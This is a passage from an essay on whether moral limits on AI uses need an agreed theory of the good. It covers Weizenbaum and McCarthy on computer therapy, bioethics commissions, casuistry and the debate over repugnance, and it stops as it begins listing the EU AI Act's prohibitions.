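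John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, goes much further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). By work he means what people do for pay, and he thinks it is bad for most of them in ways they cannot fix on their own. Employers have too much power over them, jobs are insecure, the rewards are unfairly shared, and work takes over hours that are supposed to be free. He would therefore welcome machines that made work unnecessary. A therapist's attention to her patient may be admirable, but Danaher can say that it isn't work in his sense, unlike filling her diary, arguing with insurers and paying the rent. If people no longer needed the money, those who liked listening to others could still do it.

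Danaher takes the threat to achievement seriously and considers two ways of living with it. People could merge with machines to remain useful, or they could give up trying to be useful and devote themselves to games, in a broad sense that includes crafts and other pursuits with no serious purpose outside themselves. He prefers the second, with chess as the model. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. People can become highly skilled at this and make close friends doing it.

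In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what would be left if technology had solved practically every problem. He points out that many leisure activities would lose their point, as work would. People would have little reason to go to the gym if a pill made them fit, or to study if a device could install the knowledge, and a machine might even bring up children better than their parents could. Bostrom thinks that such a life could still be very good, since people could have intense pleasure and rich experience, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals. Some purposes would also survive because other people's wishes or traditions require a particular human being. For example, if a dying woman wants her brother beside her, a machine cannot take his place, however well it could comfort her.

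This last point helps the objector because it suggests that a human therapist has a secure role whenever a patient wants concern from another person and not simply relief. But the role then depends on what the patient wants. If later generations stop wanting such concern, the objector probably has a reason to think that something has gone wrong, while Bostrom has no obvious reason to think so apart from any loss in the other goods he lists.

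The optimists need a theory of the good at least as much as their opponents do. Danaher has to claim that people can flourish without being needed, provided they have friends, challenges and enough to live on. Bostrom has to claim that pleasure, experience and invented purposes can make up for the loss of real ones. Hedonists, who think pleasure is the only good, will agree, but anyone who thinks a good life includes being useful to others will not. Woodward cites the film *Wall-E* as a warning, because its humans lie on floating couches with endless food and videos, happy but much diminished. His remedy is also alarming, since he thinks people without work will need to submit to rules of life, as monks do. He adds that a paternalistic state may have to intervene if they use their leisure badly enough, whereas Danaher would presumably prefer to leave them alone.

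Some of the disagreement is about facts. Tasioulas says that whether people can accept the loss of jobs depends partly on whether art, friendship, play or religion can soon give the vast majority of those who lose their jobs the fulfilment that work gave them. If not, he thinks a basic income won't be enough, because people merely receive it. Many retired people thrive, which is some evidence that other activities can replace work. But they have usually spent forty years doing things that somebody needed, and they live among people who still do, so their example can't show how a society would fare if nobody in it had ever been needed for anything.

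### Who we are and what we should do

Several groups publicly took up these questions in 2026, and they differ over which to ask first. In February, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, announced a nineteen-member Council on AI Ethics. In the council's founding document, Boyd criticises other bodies for going straight to what we should do about AI. The council first wants to better understand "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?"

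Boyd's position sounds like the good-first view, but he starts from the gut reactions of ordinary citizens. He takes this approach from Aristotle and from Kass's essay on cloning, and says that such feelings "may provoke more than they prove". The council also declines to say which vision of human flourishing is best, and holds only that people need some vision of their own good to act well. The overall method resembles reflective equilibrium. People notice that an AI sermon bothers them, ask what a sermon is for, and then check whether it still bothers them once they have an answer. It is consistent to ask who we are before deciding what to do, and to use our reactions to find out who we are.

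The council is less neutral than this suggests. Boyd openly lists its presuppositions, which include that human beings are rational and dependent animals, that their autonomy depends on relationships, and that plans to merge people with machines are a mistake. Danaher and Bostrom would reject some of these. Boyd also admits that gut reactions differ, since some readers will find the AI sermon efficient or even exciting. He hopes that people can agree on which questions are worth asking. Perhaps they can, but a clinic that must soon decide whether to buy the program will need more than agreement on the questions.

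Pope Leo XIV is better placed to take the questions in the council's order, because his church already has a detailed account of what a person is. He doesn't need to work one out from people's reactions to chatbots. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. But many people don't share the church's account, which is the difficulty Woodward met. Vallor's *The AI Mirror* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that anyone can answer the council's first question and then move on. She compares AI systems trained on records of what people have said and done to mirrors that show us our past. She argues that human beings have to keep making themselves, and that such a mirror can't show them what to become. If so, people partly settle who they are by deciding which tasks to keep.

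The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, presumably don't share a theory of the good, but both called for stronger oversight of AI at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September, as Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes*. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had announced that they would appear there with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) are just as mixed, and include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

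Such people can evidently act together without first agreeing on who we are, but they have agreed only on something rather general. The draft preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, says that AI tools should "amplify rather than diminish human potential". Both a therapists' union and the company that sells the AI psychotherapist could sign that. The company would say that people who are no longer depressed have more potential than people on a waiting list. The preamble can't settle their dispute because it doesn't specify which human potential matters here.

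According to Nonalgorithmic's *Can AI amplify the human life we want to protect?* (2026), Becca Rothfeld, who reported on the assembly for *The New Yorker*, found that some people there worried about what AI might diminish even if it worked as intended, and kept asking what education, creative work and relationships are for. Rothfeld ends by warning that if AI frees people's time only for more use of AI, the result is "a kind of Ponzi scheme that bottoms out in nothing". This is a good objection to some defences of automation, and it needs little theory. Saving time is a means, so anyone who recommends it should be able to say what the time is for. Danaher and Bostrom do say, though Rothfeld might not find the purposes they name worthwhile.

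Nonalgorithmic replies from its author's experience. As a girl in a library in Brčko, a town in Bosnia, she read because books gave her more to think about, and she finds something similar in talking to an AI system, which unlike a book can answer her objections. A patient could say the same of the AI psychotherapist if it left her better able to talk to her husband, but another patient, equally free of symptoms, might come to prefer the program to her husband. The Therabot researchers measured depression, anxiety, worries about weight and the bond with the program, and those scores would not distinguish the two patients. Someone would have to ask them how things were at home, and have at least a rough idea of what a good answer would be.

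## Weizenbaum and McCarthy on tasks computers should not do, 1976

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published ELIZA, a program that could hold something like a conversation. The same year, a psychiatrist proposed psychotherapy by computer. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that nobody should build a computer therapist, however well it worked. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a scathing review, *An Unreasonable Book*. Both men built computer systems for a living, so neither could dismiss the other as ignorant of the technology.

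### ELIZA and the psychiatrists

ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and used a rule attached to it to turn the sentence into a reply. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, gives the example of "everybody", which Weizenbaum ranked above "I" because people who say it usually have somebody specific in mind. If a user complained that everybody laughed at him, the program could reply with a question about who in particular he was thinking of. The best-known set of rules, called DOCTOR, imitated a therapist from the school of Carl Rogers, a school that encourages clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid.

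Weizenbaum probably wrote ELIZA as a platform for research, although *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health* (2023) describes it as a commentary on how machines could never replace human contact in therapy. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he meant it for research, based on a recently discovered manuscript and the title of his 1966 paper, which calls ELIZA *a computer program for the study of natural language communication*. He became a critic after he saw how people used it. They confided in it, and his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He concluded that a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". But his secretary knew she was talking to a program, so "delusional" may be the wrong word for her.

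The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby drew the opposite conclusion from a similar program of his own. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, suggested that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour, with human therapists helping to design and run it. Colby wanted this because he thought mental hospitals dehumanised people by herding thousands of them together, and that computers might give patients some individual attention. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, his project was based at McCarthy's laboratory, which gave McCarthy a stake in the argument.

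### "Correct" decisions on an unacceptable basis

Weizenbaum's central claim, quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), is that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but ought not to be given these tasks. He says they may sometimes reach "correct" decisions, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that the limits on what computers should be used for can be stated only in terms of what people ought to do, and that engineers cannot discover these limits by finding out what computers can do.

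This sounds like a principle objection, because a program that decides on an unacceptable basis would still do so if all its decisions were correct. But Weizenbaum also says that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", and that we therefore ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That is a performance objection, which would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer. He could connect the two objections by showing that only a being with a human life can be wise. He comes close to this when he argues that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to ours in some matters, because it does not learn about the world as a growing child does.

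Weizenbaum also had a more practical worry about letting computers judge cases. In a 1972 article, he wrote that when a computer decides, nobody is responsible for "what the machine says" and nobody has any basis for challenging it. This objection requires very little theory, because a defendant who loses a case wants to know whom to argue with, whatever her view of wisdom.

### Two tests for refusing a use

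Near the end of the book, Weizenbaum describes two kinds of computer application that people should avoid. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, quotes both descriptions. One kind consists of projects "whose very contemplation ought to give rise to feelings of disgust" in any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. Weizenbaum also includes in this kind computer psychotherapy and any other project that would replace a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

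Weizenbaum's other criterion covers applications, such as automatic speech recognition, that can easily be seen to have "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". He says such a project should not go ahead unless it meets a pressing need that people cannot easily meet in another way. The irreversibility he had in mind was dependence on the computer. *Eliza's world*, a blog post about the book, quotes his remark that a computer becomes indispensable once an organisation has built so much around it that removing it would wreck the whole. Woodward makes nearly the same point about the telephone.

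These criteria do not amount to a moral theory. The disgust criterion sorts projects by a reaction without explaining what makes them wrong. Because Weizenbaum says these projects *ought* to disgust people, he cannot settle a dispute by asking who actually feels disgusted, and Colby presumably did not. The side-effects criterion is a rule of caution that does not specify which effects are bad.

The book does contain a more general principle, that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them. A Kantian could build a theory on it, but Weizenbaum did not try to. He says that his judgements have "no moral force except on myself", and that readers should find the courage to refuse when their own inner voice tells them an act is wrong. He is therefore an early defender of something like the judgement-first view, though he did not use the term. But it is hard to believe that he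 meant his judgements to bind only himself, since his claim that computers ought not to judge criminals is about what courts should do.

### McCarthy's complaints and Weizenbaum's answers

*A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) lists the five main points McCarthy found in Weizenbaum's book and answers them in turn. McCarthy took the first to be that computers can't be made to reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied that he had written the opposite, since he saw no limit in principle to a computer's intelligence. He accepted the second point, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do.

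McCarthy also read the book as saying that science has given people a wrong view of life and is not the main source of knowledge. Weizenbaum said he was attacking the belief that any single outlook, scientific or religious, is the only legitimate one. The fifth point McCarthy found in the book was that certain people and institutions are bad. Weizenbaum answered that he would call very few people bad, Hitler and Himmler among them. He said that some of his colleagues held dangerous views, but that people should discuss those views and not suppress them. He did call the Department of Defense bad on the whole.

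Some of the quarrel was personal and has no bearing on whether the arguments are good. McCarthy attributed the book's positions to New Left ideology and connected it with struggles over appointments at MIT. Weizenbaum called such tactics indecent.

McCarthy's most serious complaint was that the book's moralising was both vehement and vague, which he thought would invite abuse by whoever got to interpret it. Weizenbaum had written that anyone with a clear sense of their own identity has no need to ask how to act. McCarthy found this "menacing" because it seemed to require a priesthood to apply it to particular cases, and he thought that priests "quickly crystallize around any potential center of power". Weizenbaum was puzzled, because he had meant that people don't need experts to tell them right from wrong and so never need a priesthood.

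Weizenbaum and McCarthy each have a point. Weizenbaum is right that his sentence takes authority away from experts. But people who know who they are can still disagree, and then somebody has to decide whose conscience counts. Colby, too, could have consulted his inner voice and concluded that it was wrong to leave thousands of patients in crowded wards.

McCarthy asked what could be wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. He compared the objection to the old religious objections to dissecting human bodies, which the popes gave up once they accepted that one could study the body as a machine and still regard it as the temple of the soul. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but does the patient terrible harm. He feared that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that this image of human beings would badly damage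 the culture. He could not see how such a treatment would cure anyone in the full sense of the word.

Weizenbaum's discussion of surgeons partly answers the point about dissection. He says that a surgeon has to see the patient as an object while cutting but should also keep seeing a whole person, and that many surgeons lose this perception. He worried that therapy from a computer would encourage the patient to lose it too.

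The lobotomy comparison shows that removing symptoms is not enough to make a treatment good. It is weaker evidence that computer therapy is bad, because we object to lobotomy for specific injuries that doctors could observe, such as apathy and loss of personality. Weizenbaum says computer therapy "necessarily" damages how patients see themselves, but he offers no observations of patients, and researchers never tested ELIZA in a clinic. His objection therefore rests largely on a prediction, which researchers could check by asking users of such programs how they think of themselves. Most trials of AI therapy since then have measured symptoms, so his main fear remains largely untested.

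### Buchanan and Lederberg ask for something usable

McCarthy's colleague Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist who worked on AI at Stanford, was more patient. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reconstructs the book as an argument with two premises:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language.
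3. Therefore it is wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan thinks the first premise is hard to apply, since it is sometimes good to treat people as anonymous units, as when counting votes. The two premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion. A thermometer has no understanding of a patient, but a nurse who uses one does not treat the patient as less than a person. To show that a computer's lack of understanding wrongs someone, Weizenbaum has to show that in certain roles the person served is owed understanding. That is plausible for a therapist and perhaps for a judge, but he needs to argue it for each role.

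Buchanan calls the two criteria "certainly incomplete". Almost any research worth applying in the next century, whether on energy, transport or communication, would have side effects that nobody could foresee. The criterion about side effects therefore excludes too much unless we also ask how bad they might be and what people would lose if the research stopped. Weizenbaum's clause about pressing needs helps, but people must still judge which needs are pressing. Buchanan also doubts the appeal to the inner voice, because we can't know what another scientist's conscience tells him, and knowing that he has consulted it does little to make us safer.

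McCarthy argues instead that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and if the manager who uses it understands the basis of its decisions and is willing to override them. These conditions are much easier to check than disgust. They address Weizenbaum's complaint that nobody is responsible for the machine's output, but not his belief that some tasks should remain human even if the machine's reasoning can be explained perfectly.

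In a September 1976 email, Weizenbaum told Buchanan that he did not find the review offensive and thought it deep enough to deserve a careful answer, but that he had no time to write one. He had already answered McCarthy, though McCarthy gave him much less to think about.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, wrote that he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous, and noted that people can still argue about Gutenberg and Galileo. He asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them found it useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He also asked whether an experiment could show that such a program helps in therapy at a reasonable cost. He was sceptical, but did not treat that as a reason to dismiss the idea.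 He thought that a patient does much of the work in therapy, and that a machine might assist with it as a book does.

The questions about therapy do not appear in the draft that Lederberg (1976) sent to McCarthy in March. In both versions, Lederberg grants Weizenbaum one persuasive argument, that compassion and judgement depend on the lifelong experience of being human, especially of "having shared love". He infers that many realms will remain uniquely human. He also answers the fear that a mechanical picture of the mind will lead people to treat one another as machines. The worst tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, believed firmly in a special life force and merely thought that their own people had more of it. He is right that cruelty does not require a mechanistic philosophy, though one could reply that the Nazis also used the language of biology and efficiency when it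 suited them. Weizenbaum gives little evidence that a mechanistic philosophy produces cruelty.

### What McCarthy could fairly ask for

Weizenbaum summed up McCarthy's challenge as "Show me a way to knowledge besides science!" He replied by asking whether any authentic account of human beings could avoid resting on philosophical and moral thinking. He had earlier asked whether science was how McCarthy knew that the man he called his father was his biological father. The example is weak, since a blood test could in some cases have proved McCarthy wrong. Weizenbaum could have made the point better with McCarthy's own question about therapy, in which McCarthy assumed that it is good to cure people. McCarthy was surely right, but no experiment had taught him this, so he could hardly refuse to count a moral judgement as knowledge because science had not established it. If he was demanding scientific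 criteria before Weizenbaum could *know* that a use was wrong, he was assuming what was in dispute.

When McCarthy asked what is wrong with a therapy program that cures people, he also assumed that everyone agrees on what a cure is. Weizenbaum replied that they do not. Neither man had a worked-out theory of the good, but each relied on part of one. McCarthy thought that relief from illness matters, and Weizenbaum thought that how people see themselves afterwards matters too.

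The request for a *justification* was fair. In the book, Weizenbaum says that the duty not to treat life as an object is a reason that "does not even have to be spoken", and asks why anyone should have to explain it. Buchanan objects that the public and its representatives can't make informed decisions about research if scientists won't give their reasons. He is right, even if reasons must end somewhere, as Williams thinks, because other people can't examine a final reason unless it is stated. When McCarthy pressed him, Weizenbaum showed that he could meet the request by stating his reasons about therapy without producing a theory.

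McCarthy's strongest argument is about law. A legislator could not write "whatever ought to disgust every civilised person" into a statute without giving officials enormous discretion, and McCarthy had good reason to fear how they might use it against research they disliked. Weizenbaum could reply that he never proposed a statute, but he wanted some projects stopped, and an appeal to conscience stops only those scientists whose consciences agree with his. Precise criteria would help, though they need not come from a moral theory. A rule that a named official must be able to explain and overrule each decision, in the spirit of Buchanan's proposal, is precise enough to enforce, and people could support it for different reasons.

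### Speech recognition, therapy and judging since 1976

The remaining use for a theory is to guide people in new cases, and Weizenbaum's own examples test how well his criteria do this. They did worst on speech recognition. He expected it to be so expensive that even a large hospital could hardly afford it, and he thought its likely uses were voice control of Navy ships and monitoring of telephone calls. Today it comes free with a telephone. It gives deaf people captions and lets people who cannot use their hands write letters. Lederberg had already written in 1976 that the technology might make mass wiretapping irresistible but might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words.

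Weizenbaum was right about the wiretapping, though. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was using computers to sort through nearly all cables and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States, and he thought only technical limits kept telephone calls out. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that the agency had software for turning recorded speech into searchable text. The effects have also been about as irreversible as he expected. His criterion identified a technology that deserved careful thought, but he reached a doubtful verdict because he misjudged its cost and usefulness. A complete moral theory would not have prevented this mistake, since a utilitarian with the same forecasts would have rejected the project too.

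Weizenbaum's criterion of disgust has held up worse on his own leading example, connecting a brain to a computer. Surgeons have since placed electrodes in the visual cortex of a few blind volunteers so that a camera and a computer can give them a crude form of sight. This work depended on earlier experiments with animals, which some people still object to because of what the animals suffered. Hardly anyone is disgusted by the connection itself once they know what it is for, which suggests that Weizenbaum was reacting to its unfamiliarity.

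Weizenbaum's verdict on therapy is still in dispute. He held that a program could offer "no humane therapy of any kind". That is too sweeping if it means that nobody could benefit, since people in the Therabot trial did, but it may still be true if humane therapy means being understood by somebody. Lederberg's suspicion that users are not simply confused has also gained support. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* reports that in 2023 OpenAI's head of safety, who can't have mistaken ChatGPT for a person, described a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with its voice mode. If such conversations are wrong, it is not always because the user has been fooled. Weizenbaum's better argument concerns how they affect people's idea of themselves.

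Weizenbaum's case against computer judges has held up best, although he gave some poor reasons for it. He thought that a computer could decide only by applying logic, and that its calculation "could have only one outcome". A modern language model learns from a vast amount of human writing and can generate different answers to the same question, with reasons for any of them. But those reasons may not be what produced the answer, and a prisoner still has nobody to hold responsible for the decision. Weizenbaum was already making this complaint in 1972, when computers were far too crude for any court to use.

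## Commissions and laws that set limits without an agreed theory

McCarthy doubted that people could turn moral objections to research into rules without giving arbitrary power to whoever interpreted them. When he wrote his review, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research was already working on such rules. Congress had set it up in 1974 to identify the ethical principles behind research on human beings and to recommend rules. Two years earlier, the public had learned of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis for forty years without treating them.

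### Eleven commissioners and the problem of children

In *Equity and Principles* (1982), Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the Commission's staff, gives the best-known account of how it worked. Five of the eleven commissioners were scientists, and the others included lawyers and theologians. They nearly always came close to agreement, even on detailed recommendations, provided that they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier ones. One onlooker had expected to see "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote". The commissioners did disagree about their reasons for agreeing, with the Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

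Toulmin concluded that the commissioners were surer of their particular judgements than of the principles that supposedly supported them. He came to suspect that people appeal to principles mainly to fit a moral conclusion to their other beliefs, rather than to give it a firmer foundation. Watching the commissioners led him to this judgement-first view, but he was reporting on other people's certainty, and he later wrote a book defending the method he thought they had used.

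Other participants partly confirm what he says. Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, recalls in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that they "believed, as principalists, they worked as casuists", meaning that they accepted general principles but reasoned from cases. The Commission's *Belmont Report* did set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted most of that report, told an interviewer for the US health department that he had asked the staff director what the principles meant. The director was not sure, and was not sure that the Commission knew either.

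The commissioners may still have had a theory in mind. Jonsen says they read Hans Jonas and the theologian Paul Ramsey on experiments with human subjects, and that nobody could read this material without seeing the importance of respecting a person's autonomy. The 1995 essay *Public Moral Discourse* presents the *Belmont Report* as the place where the Commission developed its general moral principles, but the commissioners could have relied on such principles for years before anyone wrote them down.

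The commissioners found it hardest to agree about research on children. Beauchamp (2006), in *Children and Clinical Research*, says that for about a year the Commission could not decide how much risk researchers may impose on a child who will get no benefit from the study. Some members argued that a strict limit would halt research on childhood diseases and so harm children who fell ill later. Others argued that nobody may use a child, who cannot consent, for the sake of science. The Commission allowed slightly more than minimal risk if the procedures resembled ones the child already knew and the study was likely to produce important knowledge about the child's disorder. Two commissioners dissented, objecting that the recommendation rested on utilitarian reasoning. One added that it put a second burden on children who were already sick.

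Toulmin says the commissioners began to disagree about their reasons only after they had agreed on what to recommend, but two commissioners objected to the principle behind the recommendation while the Commission was still making it. Beauchamp thinks they described the majority's reasoning fairly, although the majority had other commitments as well. The Commission had no general answer for research that put children at greater risk in an emergency such as a polio epidemic. Jonsen told HHS that the Commission left this question until someone knew how urgent the situation was and how likely the harm was.

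Most of the Commission's recommendations became federal regulations, which American researchers must follow at home and abroad. Its principles, set out in the *Belmont Report*, are less familiar. When Jonsen spoke in Portland to members of research review boards, he found that many knew the regulations but nothing about the report. They were enforcing limits every week without knowing the official principles, let alone a moral theory that might justify them.

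### Reasoning from clear cases

Jonsen and Toulmin defended the Commission's method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). A casuist starts with a paradigm, a case of cruelty or honesty, for example, that is so clear even a small child can judge it. The casuist then asks how an unclear case resembles and differs from the paradigm, and usually looks for a second paradigm that supports the opposite judgment.

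The commissioners saw Tuskegee as clearly wrong. Toulmin, in his interview with HHS, called it a backstop against which they could compare harder cases. He also recalled a young lawyer who told a public hearing that all research on children was unacceptable. Afterwards the commissioners joked that they must find a way of "decriminalizing Piaget". Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist, studied how children think by giving them simple puzzles and asking about their answers. The commissioners were sure that any rule forbidding such research was wrong. They could then compare a proposed study with both Tuskegee and Piaget's work by asking what the researchers hid from the subjects, what might happen to the subjects, and why the researchers had picked them.

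Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, replies that the facts of a case never produce a verdict by themselves. The fact that one man will die without another man's bone marrow does not show that the second man ought to donate it, unless people have a duty to help others in this way. Tuskegee can serve as a paradigm only because people already think that doctors should not deceive the sick. Beauchamp is right that casuists need such values, and they may as well call them principles, but a principle like "doctors should not deceive the sick" is much less than a moral theory.

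His more serious objection is that clever casuists can defend opposite conclusions by choosing different analogies. Casuistry lost its good reputation after about 1650, when this had become obvious. Jonsen admits the danger and says that unscrupulous people are eager to find exceptions that benefit themselves. The Commission guarded against this by turning its conclusions into rules for others to enforce.

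Toulmin uses the history of Roman law to explain why rules become necessary. For three centuries, Rome's priests acted as its judges and settled disputes without citing rules or giving reasons. They could do this because Rome was small, its citizens had similar ideas of fairness, and people trusted the judges. Rules came in when the city grew, junior judges without the same reputation took over many of the cases, law schools needed something to teach, and an empire needed officials to run it. Greek philosophy also played a part, but the other causes had little to do with theory. People wanted rules because they no longer knew or trusted the person judging them, and someone whose application a program rejects is in much the same position.

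### Agreeing on the decision and leaving out the theory

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) gives a name to what Toulmin saw, which is that people can agree on a decision, and on fairly modest reasons for it, while disagreeing about the principles behind it. When they can't agree on an abstraction, they look for agreement on something more particular. Sunstein thinks this keeps societies stable and allows people with very different outlooks to respect one another. In the lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he quotes John Stuart Mill, who was committed to a single ultimate principle but observed that people agree more easily on "intermediate principles" than on first ones.

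People can also agree on an abstraction but disagree about what it requires. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples. Agreement on such abstractions helps people write a constitution, and agreement on particular practices helps them live under it.

Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, distinguishes a committee whose members reach the same conclusion by different routes from one whose members compromise. Only the first reaches an agreement in Sunstein's sense. In the 1980s a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing experiments on human embryos for up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Some people thought that an early embryo had the same standing as an adult, and others that it counted for much less. Neither group would have chosen fourteen days.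 Unlike Toulmin's commissioners, who mostly believed in what they recommended, members who accept a compromise still think a different rule would be better and may try to reopen the question later.

Benjamin also repeats philosophers' old warning that agreement does not make a view correct. In a terrible American example from the early twentieth century, about thirty states passed laws allowing officials to sterilise people they considered feeble-minded or otherwise unfit. Progressives and conservatives supported these laws for different reasons, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one. The dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons, but he was a Catholic, and Catholics who followed natural law were among the few organised opponents of sterilisation. Many people therefore agreed on a wrong policy without sharing a theory, and some of those who rightly opposed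 it had a theory of the good.

### Kass and Nussbaum on repugnance

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe. The idea of cloning a human being revolted many people, and the physician and philosopher Leon Kass argued that they should trust this reaction. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) grants that revulsion "is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But in crucial cases, he says, repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He doubts that anybody can give an adequate argument against incest between a father and his consenting adult daughter, or against eating human flesh, yet nobody considers the horror at these acts less justified as a result. He concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss a widespread repugnance as timidity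 or superstition.

Kass then gives arguments anyway. He says that cloning a child would be a dangerous experiment on somebody who could not consent to it. The child would grow up being compared with someone who had already lived with the same genes, and the parents would have made a child to their own design instead of accepting whichever one they had. People can assess these reasons whether or not cloning repels them. The reasons rest on a substantial account of human nature, in which sex, love, death and children belong together. Although Kass begins with an immediate judgement, he defends it with a theory of the good. The American Enterprise Institute's council on AI adopted his starting point but has so far been more cautious about the theory.

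In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) argues that lawmakers should give disgust no weight. She has no general objection to emotion in law. Indignation, for instance, responds to a wrongful harm, and other people can check whether there was one. Disgust responds to contamination. She thinks it comes from people's discomfort at having animal bodies, which they relieve by projecting it onto vulnerable groups. Hitler compared Jews to maggots, and lawyers defended laws against gay sex by appealing to the disgust of decent people. Many people have also felt disgust at interracial marriage and at the sight of disabled people in public. Racism and greed, meanwhile, have not disgusted very many people, though they have done great damage.

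This history defeats Kass's claim that widespread repugnance puts the burden of proof on those who want to overrule it. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. Under Kass's rule, an interracial couple who wanted to marry would have had to prove that their neighbours were mistaken. The history does not show that repugnance at cloning is mistaken, and Nussbaum accepts that disgust would be relevant to law if somebody could show that it reliably tracks violations of human dignity.

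Her explanation of disgust may not apply to machines. A sermon written by a program has no smell and doesn't remind people that they are animals. If churchgoers recoil from it, their feeling may be closer to disappointment, or to indignation at a pastor who let them think he had written it. They should try to find out which it is, because indignation at being deceived gives them a reason that the pastor can answer.

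### One vote that united a council and one that split it

Kass had complained in his essay that government commissions reduce "large questions of morals into small questions of procedure". In 2001 President George W. Bush appointed him to chair such a commission, the President's Council on Bioethics. *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the council's report, accordingly begins with the human goods that cloning might serve or threaten. It also says the members will record their differences instead of looking for a "spurious consensus".

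The Council's members did agree that nobody should clone a human being to produce a child. They offered six reasons, including the danger to the child, confusion over its identity and family relations, and the risk that parents would come to see children as products. The Council adopted its conclusion "for some or all of these reasons" and noted that members gave the concerns different weights, which makes this almost a textbook case of an incompletely theorised agreement.

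The members' argument about safety is unusual because it begins as a performance objection but becomes hard to answer. More than nine in ten attempts to clone an animal had failed to produce a live birth, and many of the animals that survived were deformed or ill. Better technique might solve this, but scientists could find out whether cloning was safe for humans only by trying it on children, which the Council thought they must never do. The argument would not work against the AI psychotherapist, because researchers can test it on adults who consent and can stop whenever they like.

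Ten members of the Council recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for medical research, and seven wanted the research to go ahead under regulation. CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban* reports that the eighteenth member had missed most of the meetings and took no position. According to Walen (2002), in *Cloning for Research and Therapy, Not to Produce Children*, seven of the ten who recommended the moratorium wanted to ban the research eventually and three did not. They could vote together because a moratorium gave those who wanted a ban time to persuade the country and the other three time to design regulations.

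Members of the Council had moral theories, and one of the ten, Robert George, was a leading defender of natural law. But their theories do not explain the vote very well. Two Christian ethicists, Gilbert Meilaender and William May, voted on opposite sides, and Sandel, who thinks that citizens should bring their moral convictions into politics, voted with the minority. All the members could reject cloning children because they had half a dozen reasons to choose from. The decision about cloning for research depended almost entirely on what people owe to an embryo a few days old. The members could not avoid that question by turning to a more particular one, only by asking for more time.

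A commission's agreement also depends on who sits on it. Reason's *Split Decision* praises Kass for allowing some moral diversity, and claims that governments had generally filled earlier commissions with like-minded people to get the consensus they wanted. That seems unfair to Toulmin's eleven commissioners, who included Catholics and humanists. Still, they presumably all thought that some medical research should continue, since they had agreed to write rules for it.

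Congress never turned the Council's unanimous judgement into a federal ban. The House voted in 2001 and again in 2003 to prohibit all human cloning, including for research, but the Senate did not. Most legislators wanted to outlaw the cloning of children, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and neither side would accept a bill that gave way on that question. Britain and some American states passed bans. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child, though the danger to the baby probably explains this at least as well as the moral agreement does.

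### What the European Union prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most ambitious attempt so far to list uses of AI that nobody may sell or adopt. It originally prohibited eight practices:

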